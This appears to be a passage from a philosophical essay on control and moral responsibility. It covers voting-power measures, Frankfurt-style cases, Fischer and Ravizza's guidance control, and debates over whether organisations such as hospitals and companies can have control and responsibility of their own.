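A member of a three-person committee that votes by simple majority can neither secure nor prevent a Yes on her own, but she surely has some control over the result. One way to measure it is to count how often her vote would decide the result. The other two members can vote in four ways: Yes-Yes, Yes-No, No-Yes and No-No. Her vote is decisive only when they split, which happens in two of the four cases, so her voting power is 1/2.

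Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives the general formula for voter i among n voters:

power of i = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other voters, and v is 1 for a set whose Yes votes are enough to pass a proposal and 0 otherwise. Each bracket is 1 when i's vote would change the outcome. A voter's power can differ greatly from their share of the votes. If three shareholders hold 48, 37 and 15 percent, any two of them make a majority, so all three have a power of 1/2.

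This kind of control differs from getting one's way. Napel shows that if every combination of votes is equally likely, a voter's chance of being on the winning side is 1/2 plus half her power. For the committee member, that chance is 3/4. A shareholder with 49 percent of the votes, facing one with 51, has no power, yet she still gets what she wants half the time.

According to *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004), the psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed essentially this measure in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented much of it in the 1960s. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman distinguished two kinds of voting power. A voter's power to prevent action is her chance of being decisive given that a proposal passes, and her power to initiate action is her chance of being decisive given that it fails.

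Coleman's measures can be applied to the missile launch if we ignore the order of moves and treat it as a vote that needs three Yeses. Of the eight ways in which three people can vote, one produces a launch. Any of the three could have stopped it, so each has a power to prevent of 1. The other seven ways produce no launch, and a given person could have changed that by switching his vote in only one of them, where he was the sole refuser. His power to initiate is therefore 1/7. In the majority committee both figures are 1/2. The single figure for overall power is 1/4 for the launch and 1/2 for the committee, which obscures most of this difference.

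Those overall figures also show that the total amount of control people have is not fixed. If the committee moved from unanimity to majority voting, every member's chance of being decisive would double. Felsenthal and Machover complain that researchers spent decades confusing this kind of power with a voter's expected share of a prize, where one person's gain is another's loss.

All of these numbers depend on the assumptions that each voter is as likely to vote Yes as No and that votes are independent. If the other two committee members always vote alike, the third member never decides the outcome, whereas she always decides it if they always disagree. Coleman distinguished the "formal" power that a constitution gives someone from the "behavioral" power she actually has.

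### When others are predictable

On the strict definition, the President and a single officer start with the same powers, since each can prevent a launch and neither can secure one. Most people would find that absurd. Officers train to obey, so a President who orders a launch can expect to get it. A single officer has almost no influence on whether the order comes.

The obvious remedy is to replace "whatever others do" with a forecast of what they will do, and to measure control over an outcome by how far the agent's choice changes its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each officer would obey with probability 0.99, independently of the other, and that the President will order a launch with probability 0.01. If the President gives the order, the chance of a launch is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. If not, it is zero. The President's choice therefore makes a difference of about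 0.98. Before the President decides, the chance of a launch is about 0.01 if an officer has resolved to turn his key and zero if he has resolved to refuse, so his choice makes a difference of about 0.01. After the order, that difference rises to 0.99. The President's larger effect before the decision seems to be what people have in mind when they say that the President controls the missiles.

The drawback is that control now depends on the forecast. An adviser who thinks each officer would obey with probability 0.5 will put the President's figure at 0.25. Investigators must later choose whether to use what people could have predicted at the time or what they themselves know now. Baier and colleagues define a notion of causal responsibility that relies entirely on hindsight, holding fixed the strategies the others actually followed. If two people secretly choose heads or tails and their choices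 differ, either could have produced a match by choosing the other side. This may be a fair way to identify causes, but neither person could have ensured a match at the time.

A forecast of how people will behave is also the wrong basis for designing a safeguard. The second key is there in case an officer does something nobody predicted, and an engineer who assumed normal behaviour would see little reason to install it.

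Judging control by probabilities can even make someone look secure when she depends on another person's goodwill. Suppose a tenant's landlord may evict her at any time without giving a reason, but is kind and almost certainly never will. By this measure, she has about as much control over whether she stays in her home as an owner whose house has a small chance of burning down. A republican would say that she lacks something the owner has. Under the strict definition, the difference is that another person has the power to prevent her from staying.

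## Control as responsiveness to reasons

A person can lose the power to prevent something without noticing, because someone else is ready to bring it about if she doesn't. She may still have as much control over what she does. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, described such a situation to attack the principle that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. Hardly anyone questioned that principle at the time.

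Suppose a man called Black wants Jones to vote for the Republican but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones were going to decide on the Democrat, Black would use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain to make him vote Republican. But Jones decides on the Republican for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

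Jones could not have voted any other way, yet he seems just as responsible for his vote as if Black had been absent. According to Frankfurt, this is because Black made the vote unavoidable without helping to bring it about. The principle is appealing because what makes an act unavoidable ordinarily also brings it about, as when a hypnotist removes a person's alternatives and makes him act. Frankfurt also gives a simpler case in which a man has already decided to do something when he receives a terrible threat demanding that he do it. He has an excuse if he then acts out of terror, but not if he acts on his earlier decision, even though the threat would have made him do it had he decided differently. Cova (2017) cites studies suggesting that most people agree about cases like Jones's.

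### The sign that Black relies on

Black has to know what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests in a footnote that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Suppose the twitch comes before he decides on the Republican. Black sees Jones twitch and does not intervene.

Critics such as Robert Kane and David Widerker ask whether the twitch guarantees the decision. If it does, an earlier event had already settled what Jones would decide. Many defenders of the principle think nobody is responsible for a decision that earlier events determined, so they won't grant that Jones is responsible. If the twitch doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still choose the Democrat after twitching, and Black would miss his chance to intervene. Either way, the example doesn't describe someone who is clearly responsible and clearly had no alternative.

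The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) reviews several answers, including John Martin Fischer's. Fischer accepts a sign that guarantees the decision and argues that, even if Jones turns out not to be responsible, Black can't be the reason, because he never influenced the decision. This argument shows less than it seems to, because whatever caused the sign had removed Jones's alternatives before Black became involved.

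Derk Pereboom gives a better example, in which the warning sign does not guarantee the decision it precedes. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him, and even then he might go ahead. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him cheat if it detected him thinking of such a reason. None occurs to him, and he cheats. Nothing determined his choice, but he could not have chosen to pay. A moral reason could have occurred to him at any moment, but thinking of it would not have been a decision to pay, and the device would then have made him cheat. Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to explain why anyone is responsible, though some of his opponents think they are enough.

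So Frankfurt's case probably won't persuade someone who already thinks that determinism rules out responsibility. But an account of control can rely on a weaker point from the case, that we can describe how Jones came to vote as he did without mentioning Black.

### Guiding a car that could not have gone elsewhere

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, builds on that lesson by comparing two drives. On the first, he turns his car to the right, and he could have turned it to the left. On the second, he turns right in exactly the same way, but the steering has a hidden fault. Had he tried to go anywhere else, the car would still have veered right. On both drives he steers the car, and Fischer calls this guidance control. Only on the first could he have steered it elsewhere, which Fischer calls regulative control. (Regulative control is close to having strategies for more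 than one outcome.)

Fischer holds that responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control. In an earlier paper, *Responsibility and Control* (1982), he had instead concluded from Frankfurt's cases that responsibility need not require control. Distinguishing the two kinds of control lets him keep the common belief that people are responsible only for what they control.

A person has guidance control of an action when it comes from her own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is the kind of process that produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation, hypnosis or electrical stimulation of the brain. To test whether it is responsive, we keep the kind of process and the laws of nature the same and change the reasons. Jones voted for the Republican after ordinary deliberation. If he had deliberated in the same way but known that the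 Republican took bribes, he might well have voted for the Democrat. We leave Black's interference out of the test because it would have replaced Jones's deliberation with a different mechanism.

The same test can support praise. Fischer describes Matthew, who sees a child struggling in the sea, thinks quickly and swims out to save her. Had he considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have driven him into the water. He deserves credit for the rescue because the guilt played no part in it.

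In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt guidance control to machines by setting two conditions, tracking and tracing.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Fischer distinguishes three strengths of responsiveness to reasons. A strongly responsive mechanism would lead the agent to recognise any sufficient reason to do otherwise and to act on it. Requiring this for responsibility would excuse everyone who knows better and gives in to temptation. With a weakly responsive mechanism, the agent would act on a reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. This is too little for responsibility, because that one reason might be bizarre.

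Moderate responsiveness lies between strong and weak responsiveness. The agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes at least minimal sense, but it is enough that she would act on one possible reason to do otherwise. In a 1998 book, Fischer and Mark Ravizza called the recognition of reasons "receptivity" and acting on them "reactivity".

The technician who skipped the second check on the morphine entry is probably both receptive and reactive to reasons. He is receptive because he knows that a dangerous drug is a reason to run the check, that a deadlier drug is a stronger reason, and that a colleague's warning is a reason too. He skipped the check because he wanted to go home, but he would have run it with his supervisor standing behind him, which makes him reactive.

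A deluded technician might see reason to run the check if the drug's name had seven letters, but none if he learned that a wrong entry would kill someone. He would act on the first reason, so he is weakly responsive, but he fails on receptivity. A woman with a severe washing compulsion might fail on reactivity instead. She understands why she should leave the sink, but while the compulsion is operating, no reason would get her to leave.

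It makes sense to set a lower bar for acting on reasons than for recognising them. If people had control only when they would act on most of the good reasons they recognise, someone could escape blame by habitually ignoring those reasons.

Moral responsibility requires recognising moral reasons, not just reasons of any kind. A child may see that hitting his sister will get him sent to his room without grasping that her pain is itself a reason to stop. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks therefore require an agent to be receptive to moral reasons in thought and reactive to them in action. They call this "moral control" rather than "guidance control" to avoid committing to any one analysis of the control that responsibility requires.

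### From actions to outcomes

A bad outcome usually depends on more than how somebody decided. In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) divide the course of events into two stages, one from the mechanism to the bodily movement and one from the movement to the outcome. The whole sequence is responsive if some other movement meets two conditions.

- In some possible situation, the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent has reason to make the other movement, and she makes it.
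- If she made the other movement, the same kind of process followed, and no triggering event occurred that did not actually occur, the outcome would not come about.

A triggering event is one that would start a chain of causes leading to the outcome, such as lightning striking a house that later burns down. The two conditions must hold of the same movement. If a man could bring himself to shout at a runaway truck but never to pull its brake, and only the brake would stop it, he does not have guidance control over the crash. (The 1992 paper asks only for a weakly responsive mechanism, and Fischer later raised this to moderate.)

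Suppose that Elizabeth fires a missile at a city and destroys it. If she had not fired, Carla would have fired an identical missile, so Elizabeth could not have saved the city. Her deliberation responds to reasons, which meets the first condition. To test the second, we imagine that she doesn't fire, and we leave out Carla's launch because it is a triggering event that never actually occurred. The city then survives, so Elizabeth has guidance control over its destruction.

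Joan, by contrast, lives near Washington and learns that Elizabeth has already fired a missile at it. Joan can't keep the missile from hitting the city, but she has a weapon that can push it onto a less crowded part, and she uses it. Her deliberation is as responsive to reasons as Elizabeth's. But when we imagine Joan doing nothing, we still count Elizabeth's launch, because it actually happened, and the missile still hits Washington. So Joan lacks guidance control over whether Washington is bombed, though she has it over which district the missile hits, since that would have been different if she had left the missile alone. Whether someone controlled "the outcome" can therefore depend on how finely we describe it.

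Some philosophers are willing to give up the principle for actions but want to keep it for outcomes. Peter van Inwagen holds that a person is responsible for a state of affairs only if she could have prevented it. On this view, Elizabeth may be to blame for firing, but not for the city being in ruins. William Rowe replies with a case in which a man switches a train onto a track where a dog is tied. He doesn't know that a second man would have thrown the switch if he hadn't. It is hard to believe that the second man's willingness makes the first less responsible for the dog's death. If it did, anyone planning a murder could avoid responsibility for the death by having another killer ready to step in.

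The definition does not cover two causes that work at once. Two assassins' bullets might reach a president at the same moment, when each alone would have killed her. If one shot is held fixed, the other seems to have no effect, so neither gunman would have had control over her death. Fischer and Ravizza suggest leaving out the second shot when judging the first, but they don't develop this suggestion.

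### Sharks in the water

John sees a child struggling in the sea and believes he could easily save her. He can't be bothered, and walks on. Unknown to him, sharks between the beach and the child would have eaten him if he had gone in. Fischer holds that John is responsible for not trying to save the child but not for failing to save her.

Cases like this led Fischer and Ravizza at first to treat omissions separately from actions. They thought that someone is responsible for not doing something only if he could have done it, although the same is not true of actions. Frankfurt objected with a different version of the case. Suppose there are no sharks, but if John had begun to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought from his mind. He still could not have saved the child, but now he seems responsible for failing to.

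Fischer's later view, which treats actions and omissions alike, gives both results. To test the second stage in the shark case, we imagine John swimming out under the actual conditions in the water. The child still drowns, so he lacks guidance control over his failure to save her. In Frankfurt's version, we keep John's ordinary deliberation and imagine him deciding to swim. We leave out the irresistible desire because it would have been a different mechanism. He reaches the child, so he has guidance control over his failure to save her.

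Neither the sharks' attack nor Carla's launch occurred, yet the attack stays in the story and the launch does not. The best explanation seems to be that Carla's launch would start a chain of events leading to the ruin of the city, whereas the child was already drowning and the sharks would only have stopped John from saving the child. The distinction is a fine one, and Fischer and Ravizza admit that the notion of a triggering event is not sharply defined.

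*The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* challenges it with a case between the two. Suppose the sharks are in a pen, and a malicious onlooker would release them if John went in. If John is not responsible when the sharks are swimming free, it is hard to see why a pen should make him responsible. The argument concludes that he is not responsible when the obstacle is an irresistible desire either, because in all three cases something he didn't know about, and which had no actual effect, would have stopped him.

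Randolph Clarke and Alison McIntyre, whose work Fischer discusses, offer a way to resist the last step. McIntyre imagines a lazy forest ranger who doesn't start a backfire to stop a fire. In one version, his matches are wet and his fuel tank has leaked, so he would have failed if he had tried. In another, his equipment works, but a neurologist would have stopped him from deciding to try. If he had decided to stop the fire and tried, he would have succeeded only in the second version. By this standard, John's decision mattered to whether the child lived when the only obstacle was a desire, but not when there were sharks, penned or free. That seems a good reason to treat an obstacle in John's mind differently from one in the water.

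### Manipulated agents

By Shepherd's measure, Ana had the same control over her dart throw whether or not a hypnotist had planted the intention. Fischer and Ravizza can often exclude the hypnotist because his suggestion would make Ana throw the dart no matter what reasons she had not to. A manipulator would be harder to exclude if he gave her new values overnight, along with a new way of deliberating that responded to reasons as well as anyone's.

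Their account requires the mechanism to be the agent's own, which in the 1998 book depends on the agent's history. An agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. She learns that her choices affect the world, accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and bases this view of herself on evidence. Ana has done none of this for the mechanism she wakes up with. Even if the manipulator also implanted this view of herself, it would not rest on her evidence in the right way.

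Pereboom presses the objection with four cases in which a man called Plum commits a murder after deliberating in a way that responds to reasons. In the first, neuroscientists steer his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him only at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him harshly as a child. In the fourth, ordinary causes determined his character and his choice. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no later change makes a relevant difference, so he is not responsible in the fourth. Michael McKenna starts from the fourth case instead. We normally blame Plum there, and if the cases are alike, being programmed at the start of his life need not excuse him.

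The ownership condition is little help here, because a man programmed at birth can grow up, look at the evidence and take responsibility for how he deliberates. Two agents can control the same outcome, as a crooked manager and a willing clerk do when the clerk falsifies the accounts at the manager's request. So Plum may have controlled the murder even if his programmers did too, and some of the unease about him may come from thinking that only one party can be in control. It is harder to say whether he deserves blame, and intuitions about the cases differ too much to settle it.

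### What one reaction proves

Fischer and Ravizza defend their low bar for reactivity by claiming that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. On their view, the technician would have run the check for his supervisor, so he was able to run it for the patients.

Alfred Mele's counterexample is a man with agoraphobia so severe that he won't go next door for his daughter's wedding. He knows he has excellent reason to go, and he would run outside if his house were on fire. He recognises reasons in a sensible pattern and would act on one of them, so he seems to have guidance control over missing the wedding. Yet most of us would at least partly excuse him.

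A defender of the account can say that the fire would set off a different mechanism, perhaps panic, so we learn nothing from it about the mechanism that kept him at home. But a lawyer could make the same argument for the technician. Perhaps only fear of dismissal would have made him run the check, and that fear is a different mechanism from the idle mood he was in.

Fischer and Ravizza concede that they have no criterion for telling mechanisms apart. They rely on clear cases, such as the difference between deliberation and electrical stimulation. They add that if we are unsure about the mechanism exactly when we are unsure about responsibility, their account is no vaguer than the concept of responsibility itself. This defence may work for the man with agoraphobia, since people are unsure about both his mechanism and his responsibility.

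This account works less well for forgetting. Clarke describes Sam, who promises to babysit and forgets. If the mechanism involved was Sam's memory, which usually reminds him of his promises, it responds to reasons well enough. If the mechanism was a lapse of memory, it could not have responded to any reason. We can be fairly confident that Sam is to blame without knowing which description is right. Whether he counts as having had control can depend on which description we choose, much as whether Ben's dart throw was a fluke depended on which circumstances we chose.

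Some later writers, including McKenna and, in a different form, David Brink and Dana Nelkin, therefore locate the capacity in the agent. On such a view, we ask whether Sam himself could recognise and act on his reasons for turning up, and his record of keeping promises is good evidence that he could. A capacity can also come in degrees, so the man with agoraphobia can have a little of it and a partial excuse. Brink and Nelkin also require more than a single reaction, as well as a fair opportunity to use the capacity.

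Frankfurt's case is the obvious difficulty for this approach. With Black watching, no reason would have led Jones to vote for the Democrat, so Jones does not seem responsive to reasons in his actual situation. The usual answer is that he kept a general ability to vote for the Democrat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this kind of ability with a similar example, in which a driver stranded in the wilderness, with no car for miles, can still drive in the sense that he has the skill. Jones can vote for the Democrat in the same sense, because Black has not affected his powers of judgement.

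But a patient under anaesthetic also keeps many of his skills, and nobody blames him for failing to use them. If the anaesthetic excuses him but Black's presence does not excuse Jones, this is presumably because the anaesthetic affected the patient, whereas Black never intervened. Fischer and Ravizza introduced mechanisms to capture this difference. Attributing the capacity to the agent instead therefore avoids some awkward questions about mechanisms, but the account still needs another way to capture the difference.

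### Where the three accounts disagree

If control is reliable success, Elizabeth had plenty of it even with Carla waiting in reserve, provided her missile was accurate and she could fire it in most conditions. Chin and colleagues would disagree, because they exclude goals that are foregone conclusions, and the city would have been destroyed whatever she did. If control is power, she had the power to destroy the city but not to prevent its destruction. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, which bases blame on the power to prevent, she would not be to blame. Guidance control gives what seems the right answer, because it leaves out Carla, who did nothing.

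Guidance control looks less attractive in the morphine case. The nurse deliberated in an ordinary way and would have stopped for a good reason, and there would have been no overdose if she had not pressed start. She therefore had guidance control over the overdose, though on Shepherd's account she had almost no control over the dose. She could also have prevented the overdose by leaving the pump off, but nothing she could see gave her a reason to. Fischer and Ravizza don't blame her, because they treat knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility and her ignorance was innocent. But a hospital inquiry would badly mislead the patient's family if it wrote that the nurse had control over the overdose.

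## Whether an organisation has control of its own

If the nurse was not in control of the overdose, the inquiry may want to write that the hospital was, because the hospital chose the pumps and made the rule about second checks. But people on its staff did both of those things, so a sentence about what the hospital controlled may just be a short way of describing what many employees controlled between them.

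Individualists think it never amounts to more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their view to writers such as the sociologist Max Weber, who denied that groups can think or form intentions. In 1948 the philosopher H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous", because he thought it meant blaming people for what others had done. Collectivists hold that some organisations are responsible for what they do, in addition to any responsibility their members have. Since responsibility seems to require control, collectivists need to show that these organisations have control of their own.

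Part of the appeal of collectivism comes from cases like one that List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, takes from Philip Pettit. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An official inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy from top to bottom, yet nobody was legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List warns that this doesn't prove collectivism. If a freak stampede in a town centre injures people although nobody did anything wrong, we can't create a culprit by blaming the crowd. The ferry disaster may have been a similar case, and to find out, we have to ask whether a company can meet the conditions for responsibility.

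### A verdict that most of the judges reject

Collectivists first want to show that a group can take a position that most of its members don't hold. Suppose three judges must decide whether a man is liable for breaking a contract. By law, he is liable if and only if he did what the other side says he did and the contract forbade it. (List's version adds a third question, whether the contract was valid.)

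| | Did he do it? | Did the contract forbid it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The court can't adopt all three majority answers, so it needs a procedure for choosing among them. If the judges vote only on liability, the man wins by two votes to one. Under a premise-based procedure, they vote on the first two questions, and the law determines the answer to the third. A majority answers Yes to both, so the court holds him liable, although B and C think he isn't. With List's third question added, a court can reach a verdict that all three judges reject.

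Other voting rules have the same problem as majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can handle any combination of individually consistent opinions, treat all members alike, always give complete and consistent answers, and settle every question by the same rule, based only on the votes on that question. A group that wants to be consistent will sometimes have to depart from what its members think about a particular question.

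This result shows that a court can have a position of its own, but not that the court controls anything. We can't work out the court's view on liability from the judges' views on liability, but we can work it out from their votes on the two premises and the procedure. Judge B could even have prevented the verdict by voting, against his own belief, that the man didn't do it. So the judges had a good deal of control over the verdict.

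### What a group needs in order to be responsible

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit set three conditions that both people and groups must meet to be "fit to be held responsible". List's later wording of them is roughly as follows.

- Moral agency: it is an agent that can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and can act on those judgements.
- Relevant information: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
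- Free choice: it has the freedom and control that its choices require.

For List, an agent needs only some representation of how things are, some goal, and the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of that goal. Even a thermostat qualifies, and so does a company, but a crowd of pedestrians doesn't. Economists explain what firms do by their aim of making profits and their beliefs about the market, and theorists of the Cold War explained the United States and the Soviet Union in a similar way. List argues that if social scientists can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have some reason to think it is one.

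But in some cases the explanation has to refer to the members. List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, cites Lars Moen's argument that we can't adequately explain members' strategic behaviour without looking at individuals. If Judge B votes against his own belief to get the verdict he wants, anyone who looks only at the court's "beliefs" will miss what happened. List accepts this, but holds that we still need group agents for some purposes.

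Unlike a thermostat, a company can do something like considering whether its actions are wrong, if its members can raise moral questions and its procedures let the answers affect what it does. Some companies may have no such procedures. List suggests that the law could refuse a licence to powerful organisations that can't show they have them. He says that if the ferry company really fell short of the three conditions, it should never have been allowed to run ferries.

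A company can usually learn about the effects of its actions at least as well as a person can, so it has little difficulty meeting the condition about information. The condition about control is hard to meet.

### The members do everything

Objections to group control are old. In 1246 Pope Innocent IV argued that the Church could not excommunicate a corporate body, because such a body is only a fictional person. *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983), by the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez, gives a modern version. He holds that responsibility for an act belongs to the agent in whom it originates, meaning the one who formed the intention or plan and carried it out by moving her own body, which she directly controls. A company has no body, so on his view its wrongful acts originate in the people whose bodies moved.

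As Velasquez summarises it, this argument leaves aside negligence and omissions, so it doesn't directly cover the sloppiness on the ferry or the technician's skipped check. It also seems to give the body too much importance. If a paralysed woman steers her wheelchair through a brain implant and deliberately runs someone over, she is to blame, though she moved no part of her body. Velasquez could say that the wheelchair counts as part of her body because it does what she wants directly. He couldn't say the same about a company's staff, because they have minds of their own and may refuse. The issue is therefore whether a group can control an outcome through people who are free to refuse.

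Pettit thinks an organisation can have control of its own, and he explains how with an example that he and Frank Jackson used for a more general problem. Water boils in a closed flask, and the flask cracks when a single molecule strikes the glass hard enough in the right place. If that molecule had missed, another would have cracked the flask, because boiling water is almost certain to contain a molecule that will do so. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the boiling "programs for" the crack and the molecule implements it. Both help to explain why the flask broke.

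Suppose a nursing home sedates difficult residents every evening to keep the building quiet. A rota names one nurse to give the injections and another to take over if she is away, and a manager checks that one of them has done it. According to Pettit, a group can control what happens through such arrangements. The home controls whether somebody gives the injections, and the nurse on duty controls whether she is the one who does. Both are responsible, the nurse because she could have refused and the home because it made sure that someone would do it.

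### A rota or a statistic

Szigeti, in *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, denies that this amounts to control. Jackson and Pettit call the boiling causally relevant but not causally efficacious, which means that it helps to explain the crack without producing it. Szigeti says that if the same is true of the home's arrangements, we learn from them only what would have happened if this nurse had not given the injections. He compares this with a criminal profile. Suppose people with a certain background are very likely to commit burglary, so that if one of them doesn't break into a house, the next one probably will. The profile "programs for" burglary in much the same way, but it would make no sense to blame the profile.

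An obvious reply is that the home wrote the rota, whereas burglars don't write their own profile. Szigeti answers that a member of staff must have written it, so we would have to ask again how the home controlled that person. He also points out that people, unlike molecules, can refuse. If the first nurse refuses and the second takes over, the second has chosen to do so. A rota can't force anyone to sedate a resident, whereas Black, in Frankfurt's example, could force Jones to vote Republican.

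Szigeti is right that a rota can't guarantee the injections, but this alone doesn't rule out control, since people rarely have guaranteed control over anything. His comparison with a profile is less convincing. The burglaries would go on as before if a criminologist deleted the profile from her files, whereas some residents would probably stay awake that evening if someone tore up the rota and told the staff that nobody would lose their job for refusing. The home's arrangements affect what its staff do, which makes them look like causes. Collectivists might therefore do better to drop the claim that group control isn't causal.

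### If the group's control is causal

Szigeti considers this option too. He agrees that causal control would be the right kind for responsibility, but thinks it brings collectivists new problems.

One argument, known as causal exclusion, is that if what the nurses did was enough to sedate the residents, there seems to be nothing left for the home to cause. Jaegwon Kim made this argument famous in the philosophy of mind, and individualists should be wary of it. The activity of a nurse's neurons is enough to move her hand, so by the same reasoning her intention to give the injection causes nothing. If the argument shows that the home lacks control, it also shows that the nurse does. Szigeti himself thinks that collectivists can deal with this problem.

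List argues that a cause, in minds and companies alike, is something that makes a difference. An intention causes an action if it makes a difference to whether the action happens.

- Without the intention, other things being equal, the action would not have happened.
- With the intention, the action would still have happened even if circumstances had been slightly different.

The nurse's intention passes this test. Without it, her hand would have stayed still, and with it, her hand would have moved even if a few neurons had fired differently. The exact pattern of firing fails, because many other patterns would have produced the same movement. The home's policy passes, because without it there would have been no sedation, and with it the residents would have been sedated even if some of the staff had been different people. List now prefers this account to the one based on programming, which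 he and Pettit used in their book.

Szigeti's second problem is that the collectivist argument excuses the members, whom collectivists wanted to hold responsible along with the organisation. If the home's policy makes the difference, the particular nurses who carried it out do not, because others would have produced the same result. So if responsibility requires causal control, and causal control means making a difference, the nurses are not responsible for the sedation.

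In some cases the home's policy and the exact attitudes of its staff both make a difference, for instance if the sedation would have stopped had any staff member been slightly less willing. Szigeti argues that the home then has no causal role beyond that of its staff, so there is no separate basis for blaming it. List also allows for such cases but doesn't see them as a threat, since the group's intention still makes a difference. That doesn't quite answer Szigeti's question about what the group adds.

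Still, the nurse does not seem to lose her control just because a colleague would have taken over. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, she has guidance control over the sedation whatever her colleague would have done, just as Elizabeth had it over the bombing of the city even though Carla was ready to act in her place. A collectivist could therefore judge the nurse by guidance control and the home by difference-making, and hold both responsible.

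The drawback is that this applies one test to people and another to organisations, even though collectivists claim that both are responsible in the same sense. Collectivists would avoid this problem if an organisation could have guidance control too.

### Companies that respond to reasons

Kendy Hess argues in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (2014) that an organisation can have control of its own. She holds that some companies act from their own reasons-responsive mechanisms, which is nearly Fischer and Ravizza's definition of guidance control. On her view, such a company has a "rational point of view", a body of commitments about what is true and what is worth doing. These commitments need not belong to any one person, and members need not know that they are acting on them, as long as they would have acted differently without them.

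A company sometimes acquires a commitment because its board votes for it, but often the commitment grows out of the company's culture or out of decisions spread across many people. For instance, a buyer might switch from recyclable packaging to a cheaper kind, an accountant might then set the budget by the new price, and a designer might make the next product to fit the new packaging. The company has now given up recyclable packaging, though nobody decided that it should. Hess complains that earlier accounts of group agency, including List and Pettit's, leave out decisions of this kind.

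Hess describes an invented company, ACME, whose new practices turn out to harm the environment. Employees might notice the damage and deliberately change how they and their colleagues work. Or the costs might mount until different people respond one at a time, and the company slowly returns to better habits without anyone intending it. If an employee notices the damage but does nothing about it, she says, the employee has discovered it but ACME has not.

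An inquiry can investigate whether a hospital is, in Fischer and Ravizza's terms, receptive and reactive to warnings about its drug menus. It is receptive if the warnings reach the people and procedures that could act on them, and reactive if they sometimes lead to changes. If nurses report near misses to an inbox that nobody reads, the hospital is not receptive, even though each nurse recognises the danger. If a committee reads every report but never changes anything, the hospital is receptive but not reactive. Showing that the staff are thoughtful people would not help the inquiry much in either case.

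But on Hess's account, as on Fischer and Ravizza's, it is hard to tell one mechanism from another, and it is even harder in an organisation. Suppose the committee ignored near misses for years and then acted within a day when a newspaper called. The hospital's lawyers and the patient's family are likely to disagree about whether the same procedure finally responded or fear of bad publicity set off a different one.

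The account also needs to distinguish a company's own commitments from those that others force on it. Hess compares imposing a belief on a company against its existing commitments to brainwashing or hypnosis. The company might still be legally responsible for acting on the belief, but the action would not be free. She thinks this would be very unusual, since even a new chief executive normally makes changes gradually and has to work with the company's existing structures. The comparison may excuse companies too easily, though, because a company whose new owner forces it to cheat its customers at least somewhat resembles a person who has changed her mind.

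Hess says little about whether a company could have acted otherwise. List argues that it often could. A firm considering a new market may be able either to enter it or to stay out, and a board may discuss a safer course before rejecting it. Ishtiyaque Haji doubts that groups can be the "ultimate originators" of their actions. List replies that if this means controlling everything that led up to an action, nobody has that control, because none of us chose everything that made us who we are.

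### Doing without a responsible organisation

An individualist can accept much of this and still deny that the organisation is responsible. In a doctoral thesis, Salviato proposes dividing the responsibility into two kinds, both held by individuals. Some people are responsible because they took a direct part in the wrongdoing, and others have structural responsibility because of their connection to the way the company is organised. In the overdose case, the technician would have direct responsibility, and any managers who knew that staff often skipped the second check might have structural responsibility.

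List also thinks that individuals can be responsible for carrying out a group's decisions, for authorising them, or for designing the organisation. He disagrees with the individualist about whether this always accounts for all the responsibility. In the ferry case, each person might have behaved reasonably given what she knew, while the company as a whole was dangerously careless. An individualist can answer that some designer or manager should have known better, or accept that nobody was to blame. Neither answer is absurd, but the second would let people set up organisations so that no one ever had to take the blame.

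In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) argues that a central argument for separate corporate agents rests on a mistake derived from the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A pile of sand can weigh a tonne though no grain does, but that doesn't make the pile something more than sand. Likewise, Peter French's observation that only a group can disband or lose a football match hardly shows that a team is a further agent besides its players. Velasquez also accuses collectivists of misunderstanding "as-if" intentions, like those we attribute to a thermostat when we say it wants the room to be warmer. This is a fair worry about List's low bar for agency, but it has less force when applied to a company that can revise its policies when it learns that they are harming people.

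### Changing the procedure but not the people

We can test some of this dispute. On an interventionist account of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding other relevant factors fixed, would change the second. In the contract case, we can keep the three judges and their opinions the same and change only the procedure. If they vote on the premises, the man pays, and if they vote on liability, he doesn't. So the procedure makes a difference that we would miss if we listed only the judges' opinions.

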